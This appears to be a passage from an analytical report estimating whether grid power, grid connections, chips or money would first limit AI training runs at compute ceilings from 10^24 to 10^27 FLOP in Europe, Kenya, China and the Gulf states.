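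The Dutch government's planning rules bar data centers that both cover more than 10 hectares and have a connection of 70 megawatts or more, except in a few places. A year-long run of 10^27 FLOP on B200s needs about 73 megawatts with cooling, but the rules would not stop it because it would fit on far less than 10 hectares. The grid is a greater obstacle, since much of it is full and thousands of companies are waiting for new or larger connections.

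A developer can still do a smaller run by using an existing grid connection. Irish data centers drew an average of about 800 megawatts in 2024. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s needs 5 megawatts, or 0.6% of that. The developer could rent part of an existing data center and replace older servers with H100s, spacing them out if the cooling is weak.

To train a model with 10^27 FLOP, a European developer would need either a large new site or most of an existing one. The European Commission's planned AI "gigafactories" are meant to be such sites, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips were B200s, each gigafactory would need about 174 megawatts of IT power, or 210 megawatts with cooling. It could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over four months, or 10^25 in less than a day and a half. A government could put a gigafactory first in the grid-connection queue, but the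 site would still have to wait for transformers.

The power a developer needs also falls while it waits for a grid connection. A year-long run at the highest ceiling now requires 73 megawatts. If the connection took seven years and efficiency improved by 40% a year, the same run would need only about 7 megawatts by then. At 30% a year, it would need about 12.

### A country with a two-gigawatt grid

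Kenya has a small grid. Its regulator recorded a peak demand of 2,316 megawatts in February 2025, less than the peak for Memphis's utility. Geothermal power, the country's largest source of electricity, runs day and night, so it suits a steady load such as a data center.

The next table compares Kenya's peak with the power that each ceiling requires, including 20% for cooling and losses. The last column assumes a year-long project on H100s that uses ten times as much computing as the final run.

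| Ceiling, in FLOP | 100-day run, H100s | One-year run, B200s | One-year project with research, H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.5 MW (0.02%) | 0.07 MW (0.003%) | 1.4 MW (0.06%) |
| 10^25 | 5 MW (0.2%) | 0.7 MW (0.03%) | 14 MW (0.6%) |
| 10^27 | 490 MW (21%) | 73 MW (3%) | 1,400 MW (60%) |

Under the two lower ceilings, a project would need no more power from the grid than a factory or two. At 10^27, a 100-day run would take a fifth of the country's peak supply, and a project with a lot of research would take more than half. Only the slowest version, with efficient chips and no research, looks manageable.

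A large single load is also dangerous for a small grid. Supply and demand have to match at every moment. If a 490-megawatt data center disconnected after a fault, power plants would suddenly be producing at least a fifth too much, and more at night, when demand is lower. The operator would have to cut generation within seconds or risk a blackout. Batteries at the site could make the change less abrupt but would add to the cost.

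Unreliable power is a problem even for a small site. Kenya, for example, had several nationwide blackouts in 2023 and 2024. Buying enough generators to run the whole cluster, as commercial data centers do, is often a poor investment for training. In Bernstein's breakdown, generators and turbines cost about $270,000 a year per megawatt, with the purchase spread over their life. Idle servers and networking cost about $700 an hour per megawatt in Epoch AI's model. Even with free fuel, the generators would have to prevent about 380 hours (16 days) of downtime a year to pay for themselves.

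A developer with fewer outages than that would do better to let the run stop and restart it from a checkpoint. It would need batteries for a safe shutdown and perhaps a small generator for cooling and security. Frequent short outages are worse than one long outage of the same total length, because each restart takes time and sudden power cuts can damage equipment. Backup power is worth more if the run has a deadline. Where the grid is down for weeks each year, on-site gas or solar panels with batteries may be the better main supply.

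Such a country is likely to run short of chips and money before it runs short of power. At $31,000 each, the 2,900 H100s for a 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $90 million. A year-long run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 80,000 H100s, which would cost $2.5 billion, or around 2% of Kenya's yearly economic output, excluding the building. The country would also need a willing exporter, and Huawei, one alternative to Nvidia, has decided to keep its chips at home. For the smaller run, renting chips abroad would cost about a sixth as much as buying them and would use no power from the Kenyan grid.

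A rich country with a small grid would run short of power before chips. It could afford the chips for a 10^27 FLOP training run but would have to build a power plant, spread the run over a year, or train somewhere else.

### What runs out first at each ceiling

The table gives the first obstacle for a developer that wants to train on its own territory with government support, in a final run lasting 100 days to a year.

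| | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | neither | neither, for a large developer | chips |
| Gulf states | neither, with an export license | neither, with an export license | chips |
| Europe | neither | neither, in an existing data center | grid connection |
| Kenya | neither, with an exporter willing to sell | money for chips | money for chips, then power |

China's entries at the lower ceilings are the most certain, because its developers have already trained models of that size. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much computation as the lowest ceiling allows. The "chips" entry at 10^27 means a delay more than a complete barrier, since Horinger could do the run in about a year. A smaller Chinese firm without Huawei's supply could run out of chips at 10^25.

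The entries for the Gulf depend on how many chips the US government authorizes. A larger authorization would remove the chip shortage at 10^27 FLOP, and power would still not be the limit at that size. A refusal would affect all three ceilings, because even a 100-day run of 10^24 FLOP needs 290 H100s.

Of the four, only Europe is limited by power before chips, and only at the highest ceiling. Its developers can reduce the problem by buying more efficient chips or training more slowly. A state that cannot buy chips has no comparable way to make up for them with more electricity.
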